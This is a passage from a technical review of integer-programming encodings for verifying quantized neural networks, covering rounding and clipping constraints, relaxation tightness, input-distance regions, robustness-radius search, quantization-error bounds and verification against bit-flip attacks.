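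That gap lies in QVIP's layer formula, not in the four staircase constraints. One could include a scale and zero point by replacing the weighted sum with the expression in EQV's step (i) and starting the staircase at the zero point if it is above the format's lower limit. The borders need not be evenly spaced, so the constraints can also reproduce arithmetic that QVIP does not model.

Rounding ties to the even integer is one such case. With a divisor of 16, every value before rounding is a multiple of 1/16, so moving the border at 4.5 to 4.5625 changes only the value 4.5, which moves from the step for 5 to the step for 4. The same shift is needed at 0.5, 2.5 and every second border after that, 32 of the 63. With these borders the constraints give y₂ = 4 at the input (3, 0), so a solver would find the counterexample at radius 7 that it misses with rounding half up.

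The same constraints reproduce the two-stage kernel without a second rounded variable, because the kernel's final output is a non-decreasing step function of the integer sum. For the neuron with the factor 1.25/31, the output first reaches 5 at a sum of 111 in the kernel and 112 in the four-step formula. Changing the border for 5 from 112 to 111 makes the constraints match the kernel there, and running the kernel on a range of sums gives the remaining borders.

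The encoding can also handle activation functions other than the ReLU. Suppose a layer applies the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and rounds to the nearest quarter. Its outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the borders between them lie where the sigmoid equals 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, at s ≈ −1.946, −0.511, 0.511 and 1.946. Five Boolean variables encode this neuron exactly if the device rounds the true sigmoid value. A layer that multiplies two computed values, as attention layers do, is harder to encode because the product is not linear, and it would need additional variables and constraints.

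### Which Booleans do the work

For ordinary rounding, most of the Booleans are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues say that piecewise constraints like QVIP's "introduce many redundant variables", and the algebra supports them. In the upper inequality for y₁, each Boolean v_t except the last has the coefficient t + 0.5. The sum of all the t·v_t is y₁, and the sum of all the v_t is 1, so the right-hand side simplifies to y₁ + 0.5 plus a correction for the last step. The lower inequality simplifies in the same way:

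```
(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16  <  y₁ + 0.5 + (M − 63.5)·v₆₃
(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16  ≥  y₁ − 0.5 − (M − 0.5)·v₀
```

The Booleans v₁ to v₆₂ no longer appear in either inequality. They remain only in the choice and output constraints, where they make y₁ an integer between 0 and 63. Declaring y₁ as an integer variable with those limits does the same without them. When v₀ and v₆₃ are both 0, the two inequalities define rounding half up.

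The simplification also holds for fractional values, so the 62 middle Booleans do not tighten the two inequalities in the LP relaxation. Nearly all the looseness comes from the large coefficients of v₀ and v₆₃. For example, with M = 200 and the input fixed at (10, 2), the correct value of y₁ is 3, but the relaxation allows v₀ to be about 0.226 and v₆₃ about 0.774, which gives y₁ = 48.75.

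## Encoding rounding and clipping with inequalities and few binary variables

An integer r is the rounded value of a real number a, with ties rounded up, when it satisfies two inequalities:

```
r − a ≤ 0.5
a − r < 0.5
```

The two inequalities confine r to an interval of length 1 that includes its upper endpoint but not its lower one, so exactly one integer value of r satisfies both. They therefore encode rounding with a single integer variable, where QVIP uses dozens of Boolean variables. Huang and colleagues use these two inequalities as the basis of EQV.

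For the first hidden neuron of the running example, a is (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16. Multiplying both inequalities by 16 and joining them gives

```
16r  ≤  9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8  ≤  16r + 15
```

The strict inequality can be written as 9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8 ≤ 16r + 15, because a whole number below 16r + 16 is at most 16r + 15. The constraints make r the quotient of 9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8 divided by 16, with a remainder between 0 and 15. At the input (10, 2), the expression equals 58, so r is 3, since 48 ≤ 58 ≤ 63. At (2, 2), it equals −14, so r is −1, since −16 ≤ −14 ≤ −1.

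The second case is easy to implement incorrectly because Gurobi gives every variable a lower bound of 0 unless the user sets another. With that default, no value of r satisfies the constraints for the input (2, 2), so the model excludes this input and every other input whose sum is below −8. The solver could then miss the counterexample and wrongly report a proof.

Rounding ties to the even neighbour takes two more variables. Let p be binary and k an integer, and write r = 2k + p, so that p is 1 when r is odd. For the second hidden neuron, whose sum is 24x₁ + 17x₂, the constraints are

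```
r = 2k + p
−8 + p  ≤  24x₁ + 17x₂ − 16r  ≤  8 − p
```

Only an even r may then lie exactly half a step above or below a. At (3, 0) the sum is 72, so r = 4 leaves a difference of 8 and r = 5 leaves −8. The rule allows only r = 4, so y₂ is 4. QVIP's constraints need only shifted borders for this rule, with no extra variables.

### Clipping as a maximum and a minimum

The integer r can still be negative or exceed 63. Clipping it to the range from 0 to 63 means taking the larger of r and 0, called m below, and then the smaller of m and 63. A maximum isn't linear, but a binary variable and a large constant M can express it. Leaving out constraints that follow from the others, EQV's encoding of the two operations for y₁ amounts to this:

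```
maximum:   m ≥ r       m ≥ 0       m ≤ r + M(1 − p)     m ≤ M·p
minimum:   y₁ ≤ m      y₁ ≤ 63     y₁ ≥ m − M·q         y₁ ≥ 63 − M(1 − q)
```

If p = 1, the first line forces m = r, which requires r ≥ 0. If p = 0, it forces m = 0, which requires r ≤ 0. Similarly, the second line forces y₁ = m if q = 0 and y₁ = 63 if q = 1. At (10, 2), r = 3, so p = 1, m = 3, q = 0 and y₁ = 3. At (2, 2), r = −1, so p = 0 and y₁ = 0.

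The upper limit never affects y₁, whose largest possible sum is 9 · 63 = 567, or 35.4 after division by 16. It does affect y₂, which reaches 111.25 before rounding and clipping at the input (60, 20). There r and m are 111, q must be 1, and the output is 63.

Huang and colleagues encode each maximum or minimum with six constraints and two binary variables that must add up to 1. One constraint is redundant because it is the sum of two others. A neuron encoded this way has three general integer variables (r, m and y₁), four binaries and 14 constraints. Dropping the redundant constraints and replacing one binary in each pair with 1 minus the other leaves two binaries and ten constraints. Neither count depends on the bit-width.

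For the network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, the literal form needs 440 binary variables. QVIP's full encoding needs 28,160 at 8 bits, and this number doubles with each additional bit. But the compact form works only because each output is one more than the last and every interior step has width 1. It can't represent a rounded sigmoid, whose steps have unequal widths, without additional variables.

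### The encoding of Mistry, Saha and Biswas

Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022) separately arrived at much the same idea in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the embedded-software conference EMSOFT. They describe their work as the first MILP encoding of the problem. The same year, Zhang and colleagues described QVIP as the first based on ILP.

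Their arithmetic scales by powers of two, as QVIP's does, but rounds down: 3.9 becomes 3 and −0.1 becomes −1. A processor does exactly this when it shifts a signed integer to the right. Each neuron may also have its own number format. The constraints for one neuron follow the computation in five steps:

1. If the incoming values have different numbers of fractional bits, real-valued variables hold the numbers they stand for. Integer variables then hold those numbers rounded down to the coarsest of the formats.
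2. A variable pr holds the weighted sum plus the bias.
3. A variable γ holds pr shifted right, which means divided by a power of two and rounded down.
4. A variable q holds γ clipped to the range of the output format.
5. A variable z holds the larger of q and 0, which is the ReLU.

The shift in step 3 rests on a small theorem. Let η be the value after division by 2^F and c a constant with 1 − 2^(−F) ≤ c < 1. Then exactly one integer ζ satisfies

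```
η − c  ≤  ζ  ≤  η
```

and it is η rounded down. The largest fractional part that η can have is 1 − 2^(−F), so subtracting c always reaches down to the integer below, and because c is less than 1 it never reaches the one below that. Mistry and colleagues shift 55 right by two places as an example. The quotient is 13.75, and with c = 0.75 the inequalities read 13 ≤ ζ ≤ 13.75, so ζ is 13. With c = 0.7 no integer would fit, and the model would be infeasible for an input that the network handles normally. A verifier would take that for a proof. They recommend a single value for the whole network, 1 − 2^(−2B) for B-bit numbers, which is large enough for every division that can occur.

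For the first hidden neuron of the running example, their inequalities become 16ζ ≤ 9x₁ − 20x₂ ≤ 16ζ + 15. This is EQV's line without the 8, so the two encodings of rounding differ only in a constant. Adding 8 to the bias of a neuron that rounds down makes it round half up.

The constant can change the verification result. If every neuron of the running example rounds down, the input (3, 0) gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 4, and the scores before rounding are 32/16 = 2 and 41/16 = 2.5625. Both round down to 2 and the tie goes to class 1, so the maximum robustness radius of (10, 2) is 6 instead of 7.

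The paper's formulas are a better guide to the arithmetic than its worked examples. The formula for the clipping range gives −128 to 127 for 8 bits, but the examples clip to −256 and 255. One example also stores a bias of −21.76 as −21, although rounding down gives −22. This error doesn't affect the result, because correcting it changes the neuron's sum from 69 to 68, and half of either rounds down to 34.

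Step 1 makes the models large. On the network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the encoding has 278,485 variables, though only 522 neurons compute anything. Of these variables, 268,800 are copies, because each neuron has its own copy of all its inputs. When all formats are equal, each copy equals the original variable, and a solver's preprocessing can substitute most of the copies away.

Mistry and colleagues describe both big-M constraints like EQV's and indicator constraints for the maximum and minimum operations. In an indicator constraint, a binary variable switches on a linear constraint ("if b = 1, then z = x"), so the user does not have to choose M. They encode three maximum or minimum operations per hidden neuron, one for each end of the range and one for the ReLU. EQV needs only two because it merges the lower end with the ReLU.

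Huang and colleagues describe this encoding as using floating-point variables, which they avoid because, in their experience, pure ILP problems are easier to solve than MILP problems. They publish no measurements of this. I don't expect the real-valued variables to make solving much harder, since the solver never branches on them and equations determine their values once the integers are fixed. They also appear in hidden layers only when the incoming formats differ, and nearly all the networks that Mistry and colleagues tested use one format throughout.

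### What the tool of Mistry and colleagues solved

The tool passes the constraints to Gurobi. A preliminary test on 500 small problems supported this choice. Gurobi solved all of them, while the open-source solvers CBC and GLPK left 5 and 191 unsolved, respectively. Solving with Gurobi took 46 seconds in total, compared with about 1,033 seconds for preprocessing and writing out the constraints.

The main experiments compared the tool with a bit-vector SMT encoding. The first four rows of the table concern robustness on MNIST images, and the network in the fourth comes from the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP. Collision Avoidance networks predict whether two vehicles will collide, and ACAS Xu networks advise aircraft on avoiding each other. TwinStream consists of random networks that subtract the results of two identical computations and add a positive constant, so their output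 is always positive.

| Benchmark | Properties | Time limit | Unsolved, one thread | Unsolved, eight threads | Unsolved, bit-vector SMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 16 | 100 | 1 minute | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, ten hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 1 hour | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 100 | 1 hour | 8 | 0 | 100 |
| MNIST, same shape, from VNN-COMP | 15 | 1 hour | 3 | 0 | out of memory |
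| Collision Avoidance | 500 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TwinStream | 81 | 2 hours | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 1 hour | 40 | 20 | 5 |

The results are mixed only on ACAS Xu. Mistry and colleagues report that their single-threaded tool was 2.5 times faster there on average than the SMT solver, but this average excludes problems that timed out, and their tool timed out on eight times as many problems as the SMT solver did. They suspect that Gurobi got stuck in an unpromising part of the search. Running eight differently configured copies of Gurobi at once halved the number of failures, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

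TwinStream shows a weakness of the relaxation. Its two streams compute identical numbers, but without the integrality constraints, each rounded variable can lie anywhere from the unrounded value down to almost a full step below it, independently of its twin in the other stream. The relaxation therefore allows one stream's values to exceed the other's, and the solver has to search to rule this out.

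Mistry and colleagues also ran their MILP tool on the 800 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST problems that Henzinger and colleagues had used to test their improved SMT encoding, with 6-bit numbers and a limit of 180 seconds. The MILP tool solved all 800, averaging 5.5 seconds for MNIST and 5.7 seconds for Fashion-MNIST, while the SMT method left 288 unsolved. The two methods ran on slightly different hardware.

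The running time of the MILP tool stayed fairly stable as the format varied from 4 to 16 bits. The reported explanation is that the solver stores every variable as a double-precision number whatever the format, so more bits only widen the limits on the variables. The same reasoning applies to any encoding whose size doesn't depend on the number of output values.

### One Boolean per threshold

*Formal verification for quantized neural networks* (Kovásznai, Kiss and Mlinkó, 2023) uses one fewer variable per neuron than QVIP. Each Boolean instead indicates whether the neuron's value reaches a particular rounding threshold, and the output is the lowest level plus the number of thresholds reached. For y₁ there would be 63 Booleans, with the t-th equal to 1 exactly when 9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8 ≥ 16t.

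This arrangement suits branching better than QVIP's. Setting the Boolean for t = 8 to 0 leaves the outputs 0 to 7, and setting it to 1 leaves 8 to 63, so both subproblems shrink. However, every threshold needs its own pair of conditional inequalities containing the whole weighted sum, whereas QVIP needs four constraints per neuron in total.

Kovásznai and colleagues restrict the weights to −1, 0 and 1, which turns every weighted sum into a count of Booleans. They pass the constraints to several solvers, including Gurobi through indicator constraints. They tested one network, with 2-bit quantization and 91% accuracy, on 20 MNIST images at three perturbation sizes. The fastest solver was MiniCARD, which specializes in constraints that count Booleans. It found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the method proves robustness.

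### How loose the relaxations are

The solver's search depends on the LP relaxation, so the encodings should also be compared without the integrality requirement. For y₁ at radius 4 around (10, 2), the value before rounding, a, lies between −4.125 and 7.875, and the possible outputs are 0 to 8.

In QVIP's relaxation, the nine remaining Booleans become fractions that add up to 1. The output y₁ is the average of the values 0 to 8 weighted by these fractions, and a lies between the averages of the steps' left and right borders under the same weights. If the outermost borders are −4.125 and 7.875 instead of −M and M, every pair (a, y₁) in the relaxation is therefore a weighted average of points on the staircase. The set of all such averages is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the staircase. No linear constraints on a and y₁ can give a tighter relaxation, because any that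 hold on the staircase also hold for weighted averages of its points.

At a = 0 the true output is 0. The largest output that QVIP's relaxation allows there is a weighted average of an endpoint of the lowest step (output 0 at a = −4.125) and an endpoint of the highest step (output 8 at a = 7.5). If w is the weight on the second point, the average position is 0 when 7.5w = 4.125(1 − w), so w ≈ 0.355 and y₁ = 8w ≈ 2.84.

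In the compact encoding, r can be at most a + 0.5 = 0.5. Since r ranges from −4 to 8 at this radius, the tightest valid constants turn the two upper inequalities of the maximum into m ≤ r + 4(1 − p) and m ≤ 8p. With r = 0.5, the two limits are equal at p = 0.375, where m = 3.00. This bound is looser than QVIP's because the compact encoding relaxes rounding and clipping one after the other. At a = −4.125, for example, the true rounded value is −4, but the relaxation allows r = −3.625 and an output as high as 0.25, while QVIP's relaxation allows only 0.

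The gap of 0.16 at a = 0 is small, and the two relaxations nearly coincide where no clipping occurs. The second hidden neuron outputs 9 to 27 at this radius, and both encodings keep its output within half a step of a. The encodings differ only near the two ends of the range.

The size of the constants affects the largest value allowed for y₁ far more than the choice of encoding does. At the input (10, 2), the true output is 3. With M = 200 and all 64 outputs possible, the compact encoding allows y₁ to be as large as 63, and QVIP allows 48.75. With constants fitted to radius 4, these maximums fall to 5.08 and 4.99.

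The published encodings thus offer a choice between fewer variables and a slightly tighter relaxation. A user need not accept that trade-off for ordinary rounding, since encoding rounding and clipping together gives the tighter upper bound with one integer and one binary variable, u:

```
9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8  ≤  16y₁ + 15
16y₁  ≤  9x₁ − 20x₂ + 8 + 58u
0  ≤  y₁  ≤  8(1 − u)
```

If u = 0, these are the rounding inequalities. If u = 1, the output is 0 and the sum must be at most 7, which is below the first border. The constant 58 is just large enough to allow the smallest sum at this radius, −66. The relaxation again gives 2.84 at a = 0, and its upper bound matches that of the convex hull at every value of a. The hull is tighter only in the last half step at the top. At a = 7.875, for example, it forces y₁ = 8, whereas these constraints allow y₁ to be as low as about 7.44.

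A tighter relaxation may not shorten the search. For binarized networks, describing a single neuron's convex hull takes so many inequalities that a solver has to add them gradually during the search. In 2024, Lubczyk and Neto studied the convex hull for pairs of neurons in the same layer. According to Kim and Luedtke, this improved the relaxation values somewhat but did not make the verification problem much easier to solve.

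### A proof without branching

The relaxation is already strong enough to prove the running example robust at small radii. Class 1 can win only if z₂ ≤ z₁. Inserting the rounding inequalities of the output layer into this condition gives y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 15. The rounding inequalities of the hidden layer give 16y₁ ≥ 9x₁ − 20x₂ − 7 and 16y₂ ≥ 24x₁ + 17x₂ − 7. Adding the first of these to twice the second and combining the result with the limit of 15 leaves a condition on the inputs alone:

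```
57x₁ + 14x₂  ≤  261
```

At radius 5 around (10, 2), x₁ is at least 5 and x₂ is at least 0, so the left-hand side is at least 285. The condition fails everywhere in the region, even for fractional inputs, so the relaxation has no solution and the solver proves robustness without branching.

At radius 6 the region now includes the input (4, 0), which gives 228. The relaxation has a solution there, with y₁ = 1.8125, y₂ = 5.5625 and both scores equal to 3.5. The network's actual scores at (4, 0) are 3 and 4, so this isn't a real counterexample, but the solver has to branch to rule it out. QVIP's tighter relaxation also has a solution at radius 6, so for this network both encodings prove the same radii without a search and need one for radii 6 and 7.

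### EQV's integer program against QVIP

Huang and colleagues ran their integer program and QVIP on 100 random MNIST test images with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The plain version of their program omits EQV's bound propagation and its separate search for counterexamples. The table shows the total time in seconds, with each timeout counted as 300 and the number of timeouts in brackets.

| Radius | QVIP, one hidden layer of 100 | Plain ILP, one hidden layer of 100 | QVIP, two hidden layers of 100 | Plain ILP, two hidden layers of 100 |
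|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11,751 (30) | 332 (0) | 30,000 (100) | 4,039 (7) |
| 8 | 30,000 (100) | 2,598 (7) | 30,000 (100) | 25,121 (77) |
| 12 | 29,512 (98) | 10,640 (31) | 30,000 (100) | 29,590 (98) |
| 16 | 28,946 (96) | 18,925 (57) | 30,000 (100) | 29,751 (98) |

At radius 4 on the smaller network, the plain ILP finished every image, taking 3.3 seconds per image. QVIP timed out on 30 images and took about 39 seconds on each of the others. Its total time was 35 times as long, and the true factor is larger because the time limit cut off its hardest cases. The text reports improvements of up to 78 times on this network, but the totals do not reproduce that figure. On the larger network, the compact encoding helps mainly at radius 4. From radius 12 on, it too fails on nearly all images.

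Huang and colleagues concede that the comparison is "only intended for reference". QVIP doesn't support PyTorch's quantization scheme, so the two tools verified networks of the same shape with different weights and different arithmetic. These differences could account for much of the gap. They observe that the hardest problems lie near the largest radius at which a network is still robust, and that radius can differ between networks with different weights. At radius 4, one tool may have had an easy problem and the other a hard one.

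They nevertheless conclude from the results that avoiding piecewise constraints "can significantly improve the verification efficiency". An improvement is plausible, but the size of the matrix alone would not produce a 35-fold difference. At 8 bits, a neuron in the first hidden layer has about 2,600 terms in QVIP's encoding and about 1,600 in the compact one, since the 784 weights appear twice in both. If the encoding accounts for most of the difference, branching is the more likely cause, because QVIP gives the solver thousands of Booleans whose 0 branch rules out only one output value.

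Running both encodings on the same network with identical weights, arithmetic and variable bounds would distinguish between these explanations. QVIP's power-of-two arithmetic is a special case of EQV's, so EQV could verify QVIP's networks directly. No later study seems to have made this comparison.

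## Encoding the input region and the property to be checked

The layer constraints, in either encoding, cover every input the network can receive. The model still lacks the input region and the violated property.

### Four ways to measure distance

For the L∞ distance, bounds on each input are enough. With reference input û, radius r and an input range from lb to ub, they are

```
max(û_i − r, lb)  ≤  x_i  ≤  min(û_i + r, ub)
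```

A radius of 4 around the input (10, 2) gives the bounds 6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6. The lower bound on x₂ is 0 instead of −2 because x₂ can't be negative.

The L1 distance adds up the changes in all coordinates. Zhang and colleagues introduce one variable d_i per input for the size of its change:

```
−d_i  ≤  x_i − û_i  ≤  d_i          d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n  ≤  r
```

The variable d_i may be larger than the actual change. This is harmless because if the d_i add up to at most r, the actual changes do too.

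The L0 distance counts how many coordinates change, however far each one moves. It suits an attacker who can repaint a few pixels completely. Zhang and colleagues encode it with the staircase constraints, using a function that is 0 at the reference value and 1 on either side. In their formula the upper step stops just short of the top of the input range, so a changed input can never take the value 63 in the running example, or 255 in an 8-bit image. If only fully white pixels caused a misclassification, the solver would report a false proof. Extending the step by 1 repairs the formula, but one binary variable per input also does the job:

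```
−10·d₁  ≤  x₁ − 10  ≤  53·d₁
 −2·d₂  ≤  x₂ − 2   ≤  61·d₂
d₁ + d₂  ≤  r
```

With d₁ = 0 the input x₁ must equal 10, and with d₁ = 1 it can be anything from 0 to 63.

The L2 input region contains every x within straight-line distance r of û, which gives the constraint Σ(x_i − û_i)² ≤ r². This constraint is quadratic, so an integer linear program can't include it directly. Zhang and colleagues rely on Gurobi's support for integer quadratic constraints. They mention a conversion to linear constraints through bitwise computations but call it "non-trivial".

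Because the inputs are integers, there is an easier conversion. Write t for x_i − û_i. For any integer k,

```
t²  ≥  (2k + 1)·t − k(k + 1)
```

because the two sides differ by (t − k)(t − k − 1), a product of two consecutive integers, which is never negative. The sides are equal at t = k and t = k + 1. A variable s_i that satisfies this inequality in place of t², for every k from −r to r − 1, is therefore at least t² whenever the change is at most r, and exceeds r² for any larger change. The linear constraint Σ s_i ≤ r² then describes the region exactly. At radius 4 an image with 784 pixels needs 6,272 inequalities and no binary variables.

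The distances behave differently on the small network:

| Distance | Extra variables per input | Inputs within radius 4 of (10, 2) | Maximum robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | none | 63 | 7 |
| L2 | none, with a quadratic constraint | 43 | 7 |
| L1 | one | 37 | 7 |
| L0 | one binary | all 4,096 | 0 |

The first three radii agree because the counterexample (2, 2) differs from (10, 2) only in one coordinate, by 8. For the same reason, the network is not robust to arbitrary changes to a single input.

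Zhang and colleagues use the input region to narrow each neuron's range before solving, but their bounds for L2 are too tight. They let each input change by at most √r, rounded down, although their own constraint allows a single input to change by r. At radius 8 around (10, 2), this would restrict x₁ to values from 8 to 12 and exclude the counterexample (2, 2). They name only L∞ in their experiments, so the mistake probably did not affect their results.

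### Another class wins

Let g be the class of the reference input. Ties go to the first index, so a class numbered below g needs only an equal score to displace it, while a class numbered above g needs a higher one. Scores are integers, so "higher" means at least 1 more. With a binary variable v_i for every other class i, the constraints are

```
i < g:    z_i  ≥  z_g − M(1 − v_i)
i > g:    z_i  ≥  z_g + 1 − M(1 − v_i)
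          Σ v_i  ≥  1
```

If v_i = 1, class i must beat class g, and the last line requires at least one such class. Class i need not be the predicted class, since g is ruled out as soon as any class beats it.

Zhang and colleagues also add the inequality z_i < z_g + M·v_i to force v_i to be 1 whenever class i beats g. This inequality is wrong for classes with an index greater than g. If such a class ties with g, v_i = 1 requires a higher score and v_i = 0 requires a lower one, so neither value fits and the model excludes the input. Suppose g is class 2 and the scores are (5, 4, 4). The input is a counterexample because class 1 wins, but the model excludes it because classes 2 and 3 tie. Changing "<" to "≤" for classes with an index greater than g fixes this. Leaving out the added inequality also works, because the search for a counterexample only needs v_i = 1 to imply that class i beats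 g.

A user can avoid the binary variables by building one model per rival class, each with a single inequality such as z_i ≥ z_g. A ten-class network then needs nine models, and the property is proved only if all nine are infeasible.

The same method works for any property that linear constraints over integers can express. Zhang and colleagues also give constraints for a stricter property, which requires that no score changes. The small network violates this property at radius 1, where the input (9, 2) gets scores (7, 9) instead of (8, 10).

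### The running example, complete

The input (10, 2) belongs to class 2, the last class, so its only rival is class 1. The variable v₁ must be 1, and the misclassification constraints reduce to z₁ ≥ z₂. The whole model for radius 4 is

```
6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 14,    0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 6,    the layer constraints,    z₁ ≥ z₂
```

The integer program has no solution, which proves that the network assigns class 2 to all 63 inputs in the box. At radius 8 the box runs from 2 to 18 and from 0 to 10, and 2 of its 187 inputs, (2, 2) and (2, 0), satisfy the constraints. At (2, 0) the hidden neurons compute 18/16 = 1.125 and 48/16 = 3, which round to 1 and 3. The scores before rounding are 27/16 = 1.6875 and 34/16 = 2.125, so both round to 2 and class 1 wins the tie. The solver may return either input.

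A mistake in the constraints can also make the model infeasible. One can check for this by removing the misclassification constraint, fixing the input to û and solving again. The solver should then return the known scores, here (8, 10). The same test is worth running at corners of the box, where the sums are largest, because it will reveal a constant M that is too small.

### Searching for the maximum robustness radius

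A network that is robust at one radius is robust at every smaller one, so a binary search can find the largest radius at which it is robust. QVIP first checks radius 1 and returns 0 if the network fails. Otherwise, it checks a starting radius chosen by the user and raises it in fixed steps until it finds a counterexample. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest radius known to be robust and the smallest known not to be.

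With a starting radius of 10, the search around (10, 2) makes five checks:

| Radius checked | Result | The maximum lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust | at 1 or above |
| 10 | counterexample | from 1 to 9 |
| 5 | robust | from 5 to 9 |
| 7 | robust | from 7 to 9 |
| 8 | counterexample | at 7 |

If ties round to the even integer, the answer is 6. Whatever the starting radius, the search has to check the two radii on either side of the boundary, which are usually the hardest.

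One could instead make r a variable and solve a single optimization problem. Zhang and colleagues describe its objective as maximizing the radius, but a solver that looks for counterexamples has to minimize their distance:

```
minimize r    subject to    −r ≤ x₁ − 10 ≤ r,    −r ≤ x₂ − 2 ≤ r,    the layer constraints,    z₁ ≥ z₂
```

The minimum here is 8, so the maximum robustness radius is 7. Zhang and colleagues found this approach computationally intensive and usable only for small networks, though they give no timings. The computation is probably heavy because r is unknown, so each input can take any of its values and the solver starts without the narrow neuron ranges and small constants that a fixed box provides. The solver must still prove that no closer counterexample exists, which is harder with the looser model. Capping r at the distance of a known counterexample would recover some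 of the tightness.

They tested the binary search on 100 MNIST images and two networks with 64 hidden neurons. The starting radius and the step were both 10, and each image had a two-hour limit. At 6 bits, the search finished for 68 images, taking 1,042 seconds and finding a radius of 9 on average. At 4 bits, it finished for 59 images, taking 1,007 seconds and finding a radius of 5 on average. Inputs have 8 bits, so a radius of 9 is about 3.5% of the brightness range.

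Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 6-bit network is more robust. The gap is large, but each average covers only the images on which the search finished, which may differ between the two networks. The comparison also uses only one trained network at each bit-width, so some of the difference may come from training.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

The constraints can also describe two networks at once. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) verifies that quantization changes a network's output by less than a given bound ε for every input in an L∞ region. For classifiers, it bounds the change only in the score of the class that the real-valued network predicts for the reference input.

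Their example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

```
real-valued:    h₁ = max(0, 1.2a − 0.2b)              h₂ = max(0, −0.7a + 0.8b)              out = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂
quantized:      H₁ = clip(round((5A − B)/16), 0, 15)   H₂ = clip(round((−3A + 3B)/16), 0, 15)   OUT = (H₁ + 3H₂)/16
```

The integer inputs A and B range from 0 to 15, and the real-valued network receives a = A/15 and b = B/15. The largest error within radius 1 is 0.067, at (9, 6), where the quantized output is 2/16 = 0.125 and the real-valued output is 0.192. This maximum depends on the rounding rule. At (9, 5) the first hidden neuron is exactly 2.5 before rounding, and rounding it to 2 instead of 3 would raise the largest error to 0.071.

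A simple way to bound the error is to compute an output range for each network separately and subtract one range from the other. This allows combinations that never occur, such as a high output from one network and a low output from the other on the same input. QEBVerif's difference analysis instead follows the error itself through the layers. For the first hidden neuron at radius 3 around (9, 6), where A lies between 6 and 12 and B between 3 and 9, the error has three sources:

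- The quantized network treats A as A/16 and the real-valued one as A/15, a difference between −0.05 and −0.025 for A. The stored weights 1.25 and −0.25 multiply this difference and the matching one for B.
- Quantization changed the weights by 0.05 and −0.05, and these changes multiply the inputs.
- Rounding adds up to 0.125 in either direction.

Together they bound the error between −0.194 and 0.133. The analysis then compares the quantized neuron's clip with the real-valued neuron's ReLU. The ReLU has three possible states (always active, always inactive or either) and the clip has six, giving 18 combinations, several of which share a rule. The resulting bounds on the output error are −0.245 and 0.118.

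Checking all 49 inputs by hand shows that the true error lies between −0.152 and 0.002, while subtracting plain interval bounds gives −0.354 to 0.330. The difference analysis proves the bound ε = 0.25 but does not prove ε = 0.2, although that bound also holds.

To check that a quantized network's output differs from the real-valued network's by less than ε, QEBVerif encodes both networks in one mixed-integer program with a shared input. The quantized network contributes rounding and clipping constraints, and the real-valued one contributes ordinary ReLU constraints. If D is the difference between the two outputs, a counterexample must satisfy |D| ≥ ε. The encoding expresses |D| as 2η − D, where η = max(D, 0). QEBVerif also adds constraints that bound the difference between the two networks at every hidden neuron. These bounds don't remove any valid solutions, but they can remove fractional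 solutions of the linear relaxation and so shorten the search.

The table shows how many tasks the analysis proved without the integer program. Each row covers 150 tasks with 8-bit networks trained on MNIST, using 30 images at radius 3 and five bounds from 1 to 8 for each image.

| Hidden layers | Subtracting separate ranges | Difference analysis, intervals | Difference analysis, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
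| 1 of 100 neurons | 64 | 135 | 136 |
| 2 of 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 |
| 3 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| 2 of 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The symbolic version keeps each bound as a linear expression in the network's inputs, so errors from different neurons can partly cancel. It isn't always better, though. On a 4-bit network for aircraft collision avoidance at radius 3, it proved none of 25 tasks, while the other two methods proved 15 each. At 8 bits, it proved 24 and the other two methods proved none. According to Zhang and colleagues, the integer program then helps verify many of the tasks that the difference analysis leaves open. Debbas and colleagues bound quantization error with zonotopes instead.

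An error bound on one score doesn't guarantee that the quantized network predicts the same class as the real-valued network, because the other scores may change too. The class is preserved if every score changes by less than ε and the real-valued network's winning margin is at least 2ε throughout the region. To guarantee the same class, a user has to verify the bound for every class or check the quantized network's class directly.

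### When stored weights can change

So far the weights have been constants. An attacker can sometimes change them in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows until a stored bit flips, a technique called Rowhammer. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a network keeps its predicted class if an attacker flips up to a given number of bits in any one weight or bias.

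In the running example, the weight from y₂ to z₁ is 5, stored in six bits as 000101. Flipping one bit turns it into 4, 7, 1, 13, 21 or −27. Six binary variables, at most one of them equal to 1, describe the choice:

```
w  =  5 − δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 4δ₃ + 8δ₄ + 16δ₅ − 32δ₆
```

The layer constraint for z₁ now contains w·y₂ and therefore products such as δ₂·y₂, which aren't linear. Because δ₂ is binary and y₂ lies between 0 and 63, a new variable p can replace the product exactly:

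```
0 ≤ p ≤ 63·δ₂          y₂ − 63(1 − δ₂) ≤ p ≤ y₂
```

The number of binary variables grows quickly with the number of bit flips. An 8-bit weight has 8 possible new values after one flip and 162 after up to four, and even the smallest network tested has about 8,300 parameters. The tool, BFAVerifier, therefore begins with bound propagation, treating one parameter at a time as an interval that contains all its flipped values. Only the parameters that this step can't prove safe become variables in the integer program.

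Only the network's weights and biases are quantized. The network converts them back to real numbers before use and does all its arithmetic in floating point, so the integer program contains ordinary ReLU constraints and none for rounding or clipping layer outputs.

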